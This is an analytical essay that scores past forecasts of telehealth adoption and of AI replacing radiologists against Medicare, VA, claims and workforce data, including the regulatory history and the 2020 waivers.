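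The congressional advisers called Arthur D. Little's estimated savings "generous". Nobody can check the estimate's accuracy, because it gave a yearly amount without a date or a level of use. In 1993 a federal task force wrote that telecommunications could cut health costs by $36 billion to $100 billion a year, according to a record in Elon University's database of predictions. The task force attributed the range only to "experts", but the lower end matches Arthur D. Little's total.

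The congressional advisers forecast that telemedicine was likely to become "fairly routine" over the next 10 to 20 years, between 2005 and 2015, if research results were largely positive. Medicare paid for 192,692 telehealth visits in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Telehealth and Telemedicine*. That was about one in every 6,000 services, if the total was similar to 2019's, which is far from routine. The forecast depended on research results, but the obstacle in Medicare was that the law did not allow payment for most patients.

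Other writers at the time knew about the legal obstacles but did not forecast when they would disappear. *Proposal for an Evaluation of Health Care Applications on the NII*, a mid-1990s paper on the planned national information network, forecast that engineers would overcome the technical barriers to fast connections in five to seven years. It also called for changes to malpractice rules and stated that states' differing licence requirements "must be rationalized", but gave no date for either. Engineers roughly met the forecast, but states' licence requirements still differed in 2019.

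### What the market researchers counted

Between 2013 and 2015, several firms published telehealth forecasts with numbers and dates. Three of them, IMS Research, IHS and Tractica, were market research firms, which sell reports to companies in the industries they cover. Deloitte published its forecast in an annual review of technology and telecommunications and named companies in those two industries as the most obvious beneficiaries outside health care.

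| Forecaster | What it counted | Forecast | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Research, 2013 | US patients using technology to interact with doctors | 1.3 million by 2017, nearly six times the starting number | just over 40% |
| IHS, 2013 | US telehealth revenue | $240 million in 2013 to $1.9 billion in 2018 | 51% |
| IHS, 2014 | Telehealth patients worldwide | under 350,000 in 2013 to 7 million in 2018 | 82% |
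| Deloitte, 2014 | "eVisits" worldwide, mostly online forms and photos | about 20 million in 2012 to 100 million in 2014 | 124% |
| Tractica | Video consultations | 19.7 million in 2014 to 158.4 million in 2020 | 42% |

The IMS figures come from Viebeck's *Analysis Predicts Spike in Telehealth Patients* (2013). IHS's revenue forecast comes from AJMC's *ObamaCare, Doctor Shortage To Spur $2 Billion Telehealth Market* (2013), and Tractica's forecast comes from AASM's *Annual telehealth consultations to reach 158 million by 2020*.

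None of the five forecasts can be scored directly, because nobody measured the quantity that the firm forecast. Medicare counted the visits it paid for, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted its own patients, and private insurers held their claims separately. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal programmes and health care providers did not agree on what "telehealth" meant. The problem predates these forecasts. In *Telehealth at the Crossroads*, Gardner and Barron reported in 1997 that the Koop Institute put the telemedicine market at $20 billion without separating services, equipment and infrastructure.

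People in the industry used the forecasts as evidence anyway. In 2014 the lobbying firm ML Strategies told clients that telehealth's recent progress was "perhaps best demonstrated by" the forecast of 7 million patients. Readers could easily have mistaken this predicted growth for growth that had already happened.

### The IHS patient forecast in full

In January 2014 IHS forecast that the number of telehealth patients worldwide would rise from under 350,000 in 2013 to 7 million in 2018. It sold the forecast in its report *World Market for Telehealth* (Pennic, 2014, *Patients Using Telehealth Services Will Explode to 7 Million by 2018*). An IHS analyst pointed to rising costs, an ageing population and chronic disease, and IHS expected growth from wearable devices and mobile health hubs (Fierce Healthcare, *Patients using telehealth services to hit 7 million by 2018*).

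A twentyfold rise in five years requires growth of about 82% a year. No worldwide series of patient numbers exists to compare with this, but two American series indicate the actual pace. Medicare telehealth visits rose from 38,000 in 2009 to 192,692 in 2015, or 31% a year. The VA served 608,000 telehealth patients in 2013 (HealthTechZone, 2014) and 736,000 in 2015 (MedPAC), an increase of 10% a year. The table applies each rate to IHS's starting figure.

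| Year | IHS forecast (82% a year) | At Medicare's rate (31%) | At the VA's rate (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.35 million | 0.35 million | 0.35 million |
| 2015 | 1.16 million | 0.60 million | 0.42 million |
| 2017 | 3.85 million | 1.03 million | 0.51 million |
| 2018 | 7.0 million | 1.35 million | 0.56 million |

If the number of patients grew at Medicare's rate, the forecast for 2018 was about five times too high, and the number would have reached 7 million in 2024, six years late. At the VA's rate, the forecast was more than twelve times too high. Medicare's growth may have picked up after 2015. Its visit counts for 2015 and 2019 imply growth of 45% a year, but the 2019 count includes extra services such as follow-up phone calls, so the true rate was probably lower. Even 45% is far below the 82% a year that the forecast implied.

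The starting figure is a bigger problem than the growth rate. IHS counted 350,000 telehealth patients worldwide in 2013, but the VA alone had 608,000 that year, so IHS must have been counting something narrower. Its worldwide revenue figure of $440.6 million comes to about $1,260 per patient, which is far more than the price of a video call and looks more like that of a year of home monitoring with rented equipment. If so, the forecast was mainly about monitoring devices. But readers of a headline about "patients using telehealth services" would naturally have thought of people talking to their doctors, and by that definition the world may well have had 7 million telehealth patients by 2018. The forecast could then be right about the 2018 level but wrong about the starting figure and the growth rate.

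### Deloitte's 100 million eVisits

Deloitte defined what it was forecasting more clearly than IHS did. It said that video conferences were only a small part of the market, and that in most eVisits a patient with, say, a sore throat or acne would fill in a form and receive a diagnosis and perhaps a prescription. It expected 100 million eVisits worldwide in 2014, with up to 75 million in North America.

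Deloitte started from the 600 million visits a year that Americans and Canadians made to general practitioners, and judged that about half were for problems an eVisit could solve. Its forecast of 75 million eVisits was a quarter of this "addressable market" of 300 million, but Deloitte gave no reason why a quarter of those visits would move online that year. The complaints it listed as suitable, including coughs, earache, rashes and prescription refills, accounted for just over 110 million visits in the United States. The forecast was equal to about two-thirds of that number.

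Nobody can say how far off Deloitte's forecast was, because Medicare had no billing codes for eVisits or short virtual check-ins until 2019. When a doctor answered a patient's online form in 2014, the claims data usually had no record of it. The total might have been large if it included every message a doctor answered, but 75 million paid visits would be hard to believe, since the VA, the largest federal provider of telehealth, reported 2.1 million consultations of all kinds in 2015.

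Deloitte also acknowledged that "despite 20 years of predictions" of this kind, adoption had remained low until recently. Those predictions were a reference class with a very poor record. Deloitte set it aside because computers, mobile devices and fast connections had become common, which was true, but a lack of technology was only one of the reasons the earlier predictions had failed.

### How forecasters treated the rules

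Most of these forecasters knew about the rules. They differed in whether the rules affected their numbers.

Arthur D. Little assumed that liability would not be an obstacle. Deloitte urged governments and insurers to reform payment and noted that doctors would benefit "as long as liability for virtual diagnoses is handled properly", but its forecast was for the same year, too soon for any reform to affect the result. Tractica listed inconsistent payment as a barrier but still forecast an eightfold rise. IHS expected changes in payment under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, to help drive American revenue to $1.9 billion. If revenue had grown steadily to that figure, it would have been about $550 million in 2015. Medicare paid $17.6 million for telehealth that year, about 3% of that amount, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payments for Telehealth Increased 25%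 in 2015*.

In a 2008 study that AT&T, a seller of broadband connections, helped fund, the economist Robert Litan estimated that remote monitoring could save about $200 billion by 2033. Health Imaging's *Patient-monitoring technologies could save $200B by 2033* quotes him saying that hospitals and doctors "can't provide services unless they get paid", and that Medicare and Medicaid would have to start paying for monitoring. His estimate was conditional on that change, and a decade later the two programs still largely did not pay for monitoring.

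The Technology Administration's *Innovation, Demand and Investment in Telehealth*, a US Commerce Department study of the market at the end of 2003, gave the most careful account of the rules but made no forecast. It drew on over 40 interviews and found that "legal, financial and regulatory barriers" had impeded adoption. None of the firms in the table published separate figures for use with and without those barriers.

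### How much the rules explain

The VA offers the best evidence that the rules mattered. It employs its own doctors, pays for care out of its own budget, and does not need to license each doctor separately in every state where it has clinics. In the 2014 financial year it served more than 690,000 patients by telehealth, about 12% of those enrolled. The share in traditional Medicare was 0.7% five years later. The VA's figure includes home monitoring and video links between its clinics, so the two are not directly comparable, but differences in definition can't explain the whole gap.

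Medicare's rules do not seem to be the only reason telehealth use was low. In 2019 Medicare could pay for telehealth for rural patients, but they had only 0.2% of their visits that way, compared with 0.04% for urban patients. The requirement to travel to a clinic explains some of this, since a video call is less useful to a patient who has already made the trip.

Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, could offer telehealth as an extra benefit before 2020, but it still made up less than 1% of their visits. Samson and colleagues think this was probably because the plans mostly hired national telehealth companies, so patients could not use the service to see their usual doctors. Commercial insurers also had considerable freedom to cover telehealth, and use was low among their members too.

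Medicare's rules may have indirectly limited telehealth use among privately insured patients. A practice with many Medicare patients would have had to buy a video system, train its staff and change its schedule for the minority whose insurers would pay. The Technology Administration said that Medicare's policies influence other payers as well as providers. If that is right, a forecaster could not treat privately insured patients as a separate market unaffected by Medicare's rules.

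### The budget forecast that helped keep the rules

The Congressional Budget Office made what was probably the most influential forecast of telehealth, and it was also too high. In 2001, the office estimated that covering telehealth would cost Medicare $150 million, according to Foley & Lardner. Budget estimates usually cover five or ten years. Even over ten years, the estimate averages $15 million a year, but Medicare was still paying only about $5 million in 2012, according to KFF Health News.

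KFF Health News reported that Congress kept the restrictions because it worried about cost. The budget office and other analysts had warned that patients who could see a doctor online would use more care, rather than replace expensive emergency room visits. Low spending under the old rules doesn't refute this, since the warning was about what would happen if the rules were lifted. But supporters of telehealth had little evidence against it, because the rules prevented the wider use that would have produced some. Benton Institute's *Telehealth at top of health IT legislative agenda* described this difficulty when Medicare was paying $12 million a year for telehealth.

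The budget office did not assess another telemedicine bill until 2017, according to the American Telemedicine Association's *CBO Greenlights Expanded Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*. The office found that a limited expansion, covering stroke care, home dialysis and some managed plans, would neither raise nor lower Medicare spending. In February 2020 a forecaster therefore had good reason to expect slow, piecemeal change. If telehealth had grown 45% a year, the fastest rate the Medicare counts support, it would have reached 5% of Medicare visits around 2030, but it passed 5% in 2020, after the government suspended the rules.

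## Telehealth forecasts since March 2020

In March 2020 the US health secretary waived most of the rules that had largely confined Medicare telehealth to rural patients at a clinic. According to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), patients anywhere in the country could then have visits from home, both new and established patients qualified, more kinds of clinician could bill, and Medicare paid for more services, some of them by telephone alone. The waivers took effect within weeks, whereas the subsidies for electronic records had taken two years to start paying, so the waivers are a clearer test of what happens when rules change.

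KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that the share of eligible patients in traditional Medicare who had a telehealth service rose from 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7% in the second.

| Year | Patients with a telehealth service | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.24 million | under 1% |
| 2020 | 14.8 million | 48% |
| 2021 | 10.2 million | 34% |
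| 2022 | 8.5 million | 29% |
| 2023 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 25% |
| 2025 | 6.4 million | 23% |

The 2019 share is a percentage of all patients in traditional Medicare, but from 2020 on it is a percentage of patients who had any service that Medicare would cover by telehealth.

The number of telehealth users fell by more than half after 2020, but in 2025 it was still about 27 times the 2019 level. KFF describes current use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but it compares 12.5% in the second quarter of 2025 with 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020, which included March, when the waivers began. Scoring a forecast against that baseline would badly underestimate the change.

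Telehealth's share of private insurance claims has stayed at around 5% since 2021. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* cites private claims in which the share was 4.9% in December 2021, 5.5% in December 2022 and 4.9% in December 2023. AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims* (2026) uses data from FAIR Health, a non-profit that collects private claims, and gives 5.01% of billed items for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.51% for the first quarter of 2026. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits* (2026), reports the relative increase. If the share grew by 10% every quarter, it would reach almost 12% by early 2028 rather than staying near 5%.

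### What forecasters expected in spring 2020

In April 2020 the market research firm Frost & Sullivan published *Telehealth*, which forecast American telehealth revenue year by year. It expected revenue to grow 38.2% a year, from $17.5 billion in 2019 to $122.3 billion in 2025. Before the pandemic the firm had expected growth of 28.2% a year. It relied mainly on interviews for its market figures and assumed that suppliers could meet the demand.

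The firm's press release, *Telehealth to experience massive growth with COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), forecast sevenfold growth by 2025. In 2019, 80% of the revenue came from "mHealth", meaning apps, wearables and other mobile devices, though many readers probably took the forecast to be about video calls with doctors. Virtual visits brought in only $959 million, about 5% of the total. The firm expected them to bring in $2.2 billion in 2020 and $10.3 billion in 2025.

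Frost & Sullivan expected revenue from virtual visits to slightly more than double in 2020 and then grow almost fivefold by 2025. No official series measures this revenue, so the closest check is how Medicare patients' use of telehealth changed over time. The number using it rose about 62-fold in 2020 and then fell by 57%. These figures overstate the wider surge because Medicare's rules had kept use so low before. The forecast of an elevenfold rise between 2019 and 2025 could still be about right, but a company that hired doctors to match its yearly figures would have had far too few in 2020 and probably too many later.

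The firm may have underestimated the surge because it was watching telehealth companies. It cited Teladoc, which sells virtual visits to employers and insurers, as providing about 100,000 visits in a week in March, up 50% from the week before. That is a rate of 5.2 million visits a year, but in traditional Medicare alone, 14.8 million patients had a telehealth service in 2020. Most of the surge must have happened in ordinary practices and hospitals, which the companies' figures did not cover.

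Forrester, another research firm, made the opposite error in *US Virtual Care Visits To Soar To More Than 1 Billion* (2020), which forecast more than a billion virtual visits that year. *Led by COVID-19 surge, virtual visits will surpass 1B in 2020* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2020) breaks the forecast into 900 million visits related to COVID-19, 200 million for general care and flu, and 80 million for mental health.

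The forecast of a billion virtual visits in 2020 included nearly three COVID-19 visits for every American in nine months. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, which used a household survey covering all payers, found that 1.84% of health care visits in 2020 were by telehealth. At that share, a billion virtual visits would mean about 165 visits of all kinds per person. The survey figure looks too low, since nearly half of Medicare patients used telehealth that year, but even a 5% share would mean about 60 visits per person. The forecast was almost certainly several times too high. It also gave mental health, which became the main lasting use of telehealth, only 7% of the total.

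In the best-known forecast, from May 2020, the consultancy McKinsey used insurance claims to estimate that up to $250 billion of care could become virtual, about 20% of what Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers would spend on outpatient, office and home health care that year (Healthcare Dive, 2020). McKinsey based the total on estimates for each type of care. Virtual urgent care could replace 20% of emergency room visits, 24% of office and outpatient visits could take place virtually and another 9% "near-virtually", and up to 35% of home health services could move online.

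This was an estimate of potential, with no date attached, but readers soon treated it as a forecast, as they had RAND's savings figure. In *A Fresh Perspective on Where Telehealth Growth Will Settle* (2021), the American Hospital Association called it a "bold forecast" and asked whether it would come true. The association concluded that much of it already had, because McKinsey's July 2021 follow-up found that two-thirds of the office and outpatient visits McKinsey had thought could be virtual now were. Two-thirds of McKinsey's original 24% is 16%, but the household survey put telehealth at about 4.5% of all visits in 2021. The survey counts a broader set of visits, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

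The follow-up also reported that telehealth use had stabilised at 38 times the pre-pandemic level. Use then stayed roughly stable among privately insured patients, but the number of Medicare patients using telehealth fell by a further 38% between 2021 and 2025.

Signify Research (2020) made a more cautious forecast. It expected a plateau in the second half of 2020, based on Teladoc's guidance to investors, and forecast that growth in virtual consultations would fall to low single digits in 2021, with volumes staying above their pre-crisis level.

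| Forecaster | Statement | Nearest outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan | Virtual visit revenue up 2.2 times in 2020, then up 4.8 times by 2025 | Medicare users up 62 times in 2020, then down 57% | Too low for the surge, too high for later growth |
| Forrester | Over 1 billion visits in 2020 | Telehealth at 1.84% of all visits | Several times too high |
| McKinsey | 24% of office and outpatient visits could be virtual | 4.8% of all visits in 2023 | Potential estimate; 19 points too high if read as a forecast |
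| Signify Research | Low single-digit growth in 2021, lasting rise | Medicare users down 31% in 2021, but still 43 times the 2019 level | Too high for 2021, right about the lasting rise |

Signify Research did best on the question that mattered most, whether use would last, though it gave no figure for how much.

### Mental health and everything else

Telehealth use differs greatly by type of care, which averages across all of medicine don't show. HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health versus non-mental health conditions* describes a study by Terrence Liu and colleagues of 14,950 survey respondents with Medicare. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents used telehealth for 45.1% of their mental health visits and 3.3% of their other visits. McKinsey's 24% was therefore about 21 points too low for mental health and 21 points too high for other care, at least for Medicare patients.

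Claims data show the same persistence. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* covered 9.5 million Medicare beneficiaries from 2019 to 2023. Telehealth made up 2.1% of outpatient mental health claims before the pandemic, 54.4% during it and 42.9% afterwards. Among children with private insurance, telemedicine rose from zero before 2019 to 30.8% of psychotherapy visits in 2021, then fell to 20.5% in 2023 (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Pediatric outpatient psychotherapy use increased from 2016 to 2023*).

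The budget office had warned that patients would add video visits to the care they already had. Medicare mental health claims rose only 4%, from an average of 9,033 a month per 100,000 beneficiaries before the pandemic to 9,395 afterwards, so most virtual sessions seem to have replaced office sessions. KFF is more cautious about medicine as a whole, citing research that found modest increases in visits and spending where telehealth use was higher.

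The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference between specialties. A therapist mostly needs to see and hear the patient, while a family doctor often wants to listen to a chest or take blood. Therapists could also give up their offices, but family doctors still had examination rooms to keep in use. *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location* cites a finding that 13% of mental health specialists worked only by telemedicine by 2022, and a practice without an office is unlikely to return to in-person visits.

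AHA's 2021 summary of the McKinsey follow-up listed psychiatry as the specialty with the highest telehealth share, at 50%, so forecasters could have seen early that use differed by specialty. Separate forecasts that summer for mental health and for other care would have been far more useful than a single figure for both.

### Short extensions and two lapses

Congress made some of the changes permanent, but mainly for mental health. The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021 permanently ended the location rules for mental health treatment. It also required patients to see the clinician in person within six months before their first telehealth visit, but Congress has delayed that requirement until January 2028. The waivers for most other care were due to end with the public health emergency, but Congress kept extending them.

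Medicare's authority to cover many telehealth services lapsed twice. It first ran out when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it retroactively on 12 November. It ran out again at the end of 30 January 2026. Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, and Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* (2026) confirms that it covered the gap. The extension runs to 31 December 2027 and, according to Health Capital Consultants' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists* (2026), is the longest so far. The CONNECT for Health Act, a bill to make the main changes permanent, had no date for a vote as of March 2026.

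Remote prescribing of controlled drugs went through a similar series of temporary rules. During the pandemic the government relaxed the Ryan Haight Act's requirement for an in-person examination. Backus (2026), in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, reports that the relaxed rules were due to expire on 1 January 2027. Even established patients would then have needed an in-person examination before their next prescription. A Las Vegas psychiatrist told Backus that one of his rural patients might have had to drive six hours.

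The DEA finalised a permanent replacement in December 2026, eighteen years after the act. Its *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two registrations. One lets qualified practitioners prescribe drugs in schedules III to V, the less tightly controlled groups, to patients they have never examined. The other, for specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors, also covers schedule II, which includes stimulants such as Adderall. Doctors who have already examined a patient in person need neither. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the temporary authority continues until 15 August. Doctors who apply by then have a further temporary authority while they wait for a decision.

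Telehealth lobbyists object that some provisions of the DEA's new rule on prescribing controlled drugs by telehealth could restrict access to them (Vaidya 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*). The DEA's earlier conditions for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs had held adoption to about one prescriber in 25 after five years. But many doctors already prescribe controlled drugs by telehealth, so a forecast of the new rule's effect has to estimate how many will stop when they have to register and keep more records.

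### Did temporary rules hold down use?

Temporary rules give a clinic a good reason not to invest. Suppose a video system costs $20,000 and adds $800 a month in profit. It pays for itself in 25 months, but the extension signed in February 2026 lasts less than 23. A cautious clinic would wait, and the earlier short renewals would have given it even more reason to. Telehealth use lasted best in mental health, where Congress had made the main change permanent, which fits this explanation.

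Uncertainty over the waivers fits the timing of the decline less well. The number of Medicare telehealth users fell by 7.9 million between 2020 and 2023, but by only 0.6 million between 2023 and 2025, when Congress was renewing the waivers for short periods and let them lapse. DecisionHealth's *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* (2026) suggests that the shutdown and the uncertainty may explain the dip in 2025. That is plausible, but the dip was only about 1.5 percentage points.

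Private insurers are a better test of whether the temporary rules held telehealth back, because the expiry dates in Medicare law did not bind them. Telehealth still stayed at about 5% of their claims, and FAIR Health's *Mental Health Conditions the Top-Ranking Telehealth Diagnostic Category in Every Age Group* (2026) shows the same concentration in mental health. If the temporary rules had been the main obstacle, privately insured patients should have used much more telehealth for other kinds of care. Some clinics may have limited telehealth for all their patients because of Medicare, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect, but it suggests the effect was fairly small.

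Medicare's payment rules gave some providers another reason to prefer in-person visits. Since 2024 Medicare has paid doctors the same for a telehealth visit to a patient at home as for a visit in an ordinary office. But when a patient comes to a hospital's outpatient department, Medicare also pays the hospital a facility fee, which usually makes the total higher. The hospital loses that fee if the visit moves to the patient's home.

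Even where telehealth lasted, how patients would pay was hard to forecast. Teladoc owns BetterHelp, an online therapy service whose customers have mostly paid for themselves. Olsen (2026), in *Teladoc lowers revenue outlook amid BetterHelp demand headwinds*, reports that the company cut its revenue forecast in July 2026 because demand for therapy covered by insurance grew faster than expected and took customers from the self-pay business.

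The law does not explain the errors in the 2020 telehealth forecasts, although it partly explains those in Ford and colleagues' forecast of hospital order entry. Frost & Sullivan wrote that the Medicare changes would have "a great and temporary impact", so its forecast to 2025 depended on either an extension or growth elsewhere. Congress extended the waivers and covered both lapses retroactively, but most of the surge in telehealth outside mental health still disappeared.

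The waivers' share of the lasting rise is harder to estimate because the pandemic arrived at the same time, when patients were afraid of waiting rooms and many offices had closed. For comparison, private insurers had considerable freedom to cover telehealth for children before 2020, yet hardly any of the children they insured used it for psychotherapy. By 2023 a fifth of these children's sessions were remote. Months of forced practice probably changed habits more than permission alone had. Forecasters who expect a similar jump whenever a government lifts a restriction should therefore account for how little choice people had in 2020.

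The waivers also helped patients with no clinician nearby less than supporters had hoped. About 80% of rural counties have no practising psychiatrist, but once anyone could use telehealth, city patients used it more. In 2024, 26% of urban Medicare patients had a telehealth service, compared with 19% of rural ones, and KFF names poor broadband as one possible reason. Brown University's *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access* (2026) describes a study of Medicare billing records in which the specialists who used telemedicine most treated only slightly more patients from rural and underserved areas. State licence rules still apply, and psychiatrists with full patient lists have little reason to seek rural patients in other states.

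## Forecasts of clinical AI that have already come due

Telehealth visits still needed a doctor, but in 2016 several prominent people forecast that AI would soon take over much of the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. An oncologist who had helped design the Affordable Care Act expected machine learning to displace much of what radiologists and pathologists did. The founder of Google's deep learning project thought AI would replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the forecast that people still quote, and he specified when it would come true.

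At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes his reason, which was that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which finds patterns in large sets of examples, would do better than radiologists in five years, though he added that "it might be ten years". Many later accounts leave out the ten-year figure. The forecast came due in 2021 or, by the longer estimate, in 2026.

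The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosing from his advice about training radiologists, which depended on many things outside his field. Whether hospitals would use the software is a third question. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. That is a forecast of use, and a much stronger claim than his often-quoted 2016 remark, because hospitals could have carried on as before even if AI had outperformed every radiologist in the country.

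### Better than a radiologist at what?

Hinton's remark was a good forecast of what AI could do on narrow tasks. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. AI reached that level four years before the earlier of Hinton's two dates, a timing error of −4 years. A decade later, Knowable Magazine described AI as a colleague that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance.

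A pneumonia detector looks for one condition, but a radiologist has to notice everything else on the scan too. In *Premature Autopsy*, Robert Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed one an inch away in the other, because its makers hadn't trained it on that bone. Mousa reports that models' performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals outside their training data. Among 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital.

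The forecast was wrong for 2021 when judged against all the image reading a radiologist does. Products on sale in 2025 still mostly looked for one finding in one type of image. People disagree about how much the technology could do today if the law allowed it. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion article that quotes him, argues that it could not do so in any meaningful or scalable way.

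### Radiologists, ten years on

American hospitals did not stop needing radiologists. Counts of them vary with the register researchers use, but all of them have gone up.

| Measure | Period | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 2014–2023 | 36,024 | +17% |
| Practising radiologists | 2010–2022 | 38,306 | +12% |
| Radiology training positions | 2010–2025 | 1,449 | +33% |
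| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota | 2016–2025 | 400 | +55% |

The Medicare count comes from Imaging Technology News (2024), the next two rows from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, and the Mayo figure from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic is a large and famous hospital, so its growth is weak evidence about other hospitals. The number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only slightly, from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022.

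Vacancies suggest a shortage of radiologists, though perhaps a smaller one than the headlines imply. The recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Those 1,470 jobs equal about 4% of the 37,482 radiologists enrolled in Medicare in 2023 (*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*). Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) reports that the hard-to-fill jobs are concentrated in certain states. Part of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving the workforce. The American College of Radiology found that the share leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

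Radiologists' pay has risen as well. The medical news site Medscape put the average at $571,000 in its 2026 report, up 9% in a year, but Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* notes that only about 177 radiologists answered the survey. Medscape also corrected the previous year's average from $520,000 to $526,000, according to Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*. A separate survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found a rise of 6.6%. Pay clearly rose, but a difference of two or three points between surveys means little.

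The forecast may have influenced medical students. Wachter reports that in 2020 graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places, and he blames fear of AI. By 2024 the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. Graduates of foreign schools may have taken many of the other places, so these figures don't measure how many radiologists the country lost. But a confident forecast can still harm people who act on it, such as a student who chose a different specialty in 2019.

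If Hinton's own 2026 version of his forecast is the right one to score, it was close to 100 percentage points too high. In that version, AI would read nearly all scans by 2021, but radiologists still read almost all scans in the United States.

### Why more efficient reading did not mean fewer readers

Employment is a poor measure of AI use because radiologists do more than read scans and the number of scans isn't fixed. A 2012 study cited by Mousa found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, and teaching.

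If a department has 100 such radiologists and AI halves the time they spend reading scans, it needs 82 to do the same work. If the number of scans and the other work then both rise by 25%, it needs about 103. Fortune (2026) reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so the example is plausible.

However, the estimate of 103 radiologists depends heavily on the assumption that they spend 36% of their time reading scans. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read. If they spend 90% of their time reading, the same calculation gives 69 radiologists. Hinton had this kind of radiologist in mind. He said in the 2026 interview that he had been thinking of a former student who took a job interpreting scans because he didn't particularly like people.

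Forecasters in 2016 could have taken a warning from radiology's switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s, which made reading much faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, since doctors who could get results sooner ordered more scans.

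In *Prediction Machines*, written after Hinton's remark, Gans and his co-authors came closer by looking at the job task by task. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the software's output and overriding it, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them. Their forecast was vaguer than Hinton's and so harder to get wrong, but a hospital planning its staff in 2018 would have been better off using it.

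Hinton has revised his forecast several times. The New Republic reports that he once said parity between AI and radiologists would take another 10 or 15 years. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had been talking purely about image analysis and was wrong on timing but not direction. He then expected AI and a radiologist to interpret most images together. A year later he called his prediction "way early" and gave elastic demand as one reason. He still expected AI to do nearly all the scans in the end, but that forecast has no date, so nobody can score it.

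### Authorized, but how much used?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology by 2025, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Clearance lets a company sell a product, but clearance counts don't measure how many hospitals buy the products or how many scans they process.

The available surveys define use very differently. A 2024 study found that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice. This is the loosest possible measure, like counting "any" electronic record, because it counts a radiologist who uses a stroke detector once a week the same as one who uses AI on every scan. If the 48% used AI on a tenth of their scans, AI would be involved in fewer than 5% of all scans. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

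AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* gives the newest figure for doctors in general. It cites Doximity's 2026 report, in which 66% use AI daily or weekly and radiologists are among the heaviest users. This measure requires more frequent use than the one behind the 48% figure, but it is looser about purpose because it apparently covers AI of any kind. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure growth.

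Payment explains much of the gap between clearance and use. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that buys software to read scans must still pay the physician, so the software is worth buying only if it makes the physician faster or brings in more patients. Wachter puts the cost of each product at up to tens of thousands of dollars a year. He writes that most radiologists don't find that today's tools make them more efficient, except for tools that screen for a single disease. Issue Number One (2026), from the City University of New York's journalism school, likewise found that overseeing and validating new algorithms was holding back the promised gains.

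Regulation and liability also favor software that assists a doctor over software that works alone. The FDA requires the makers of an assistive tool to show only that it performs as well as one already on the market, while an autonomous tool must also reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurry one. Even then, malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover autonomous tools, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some contracts cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a policy clause it calls an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

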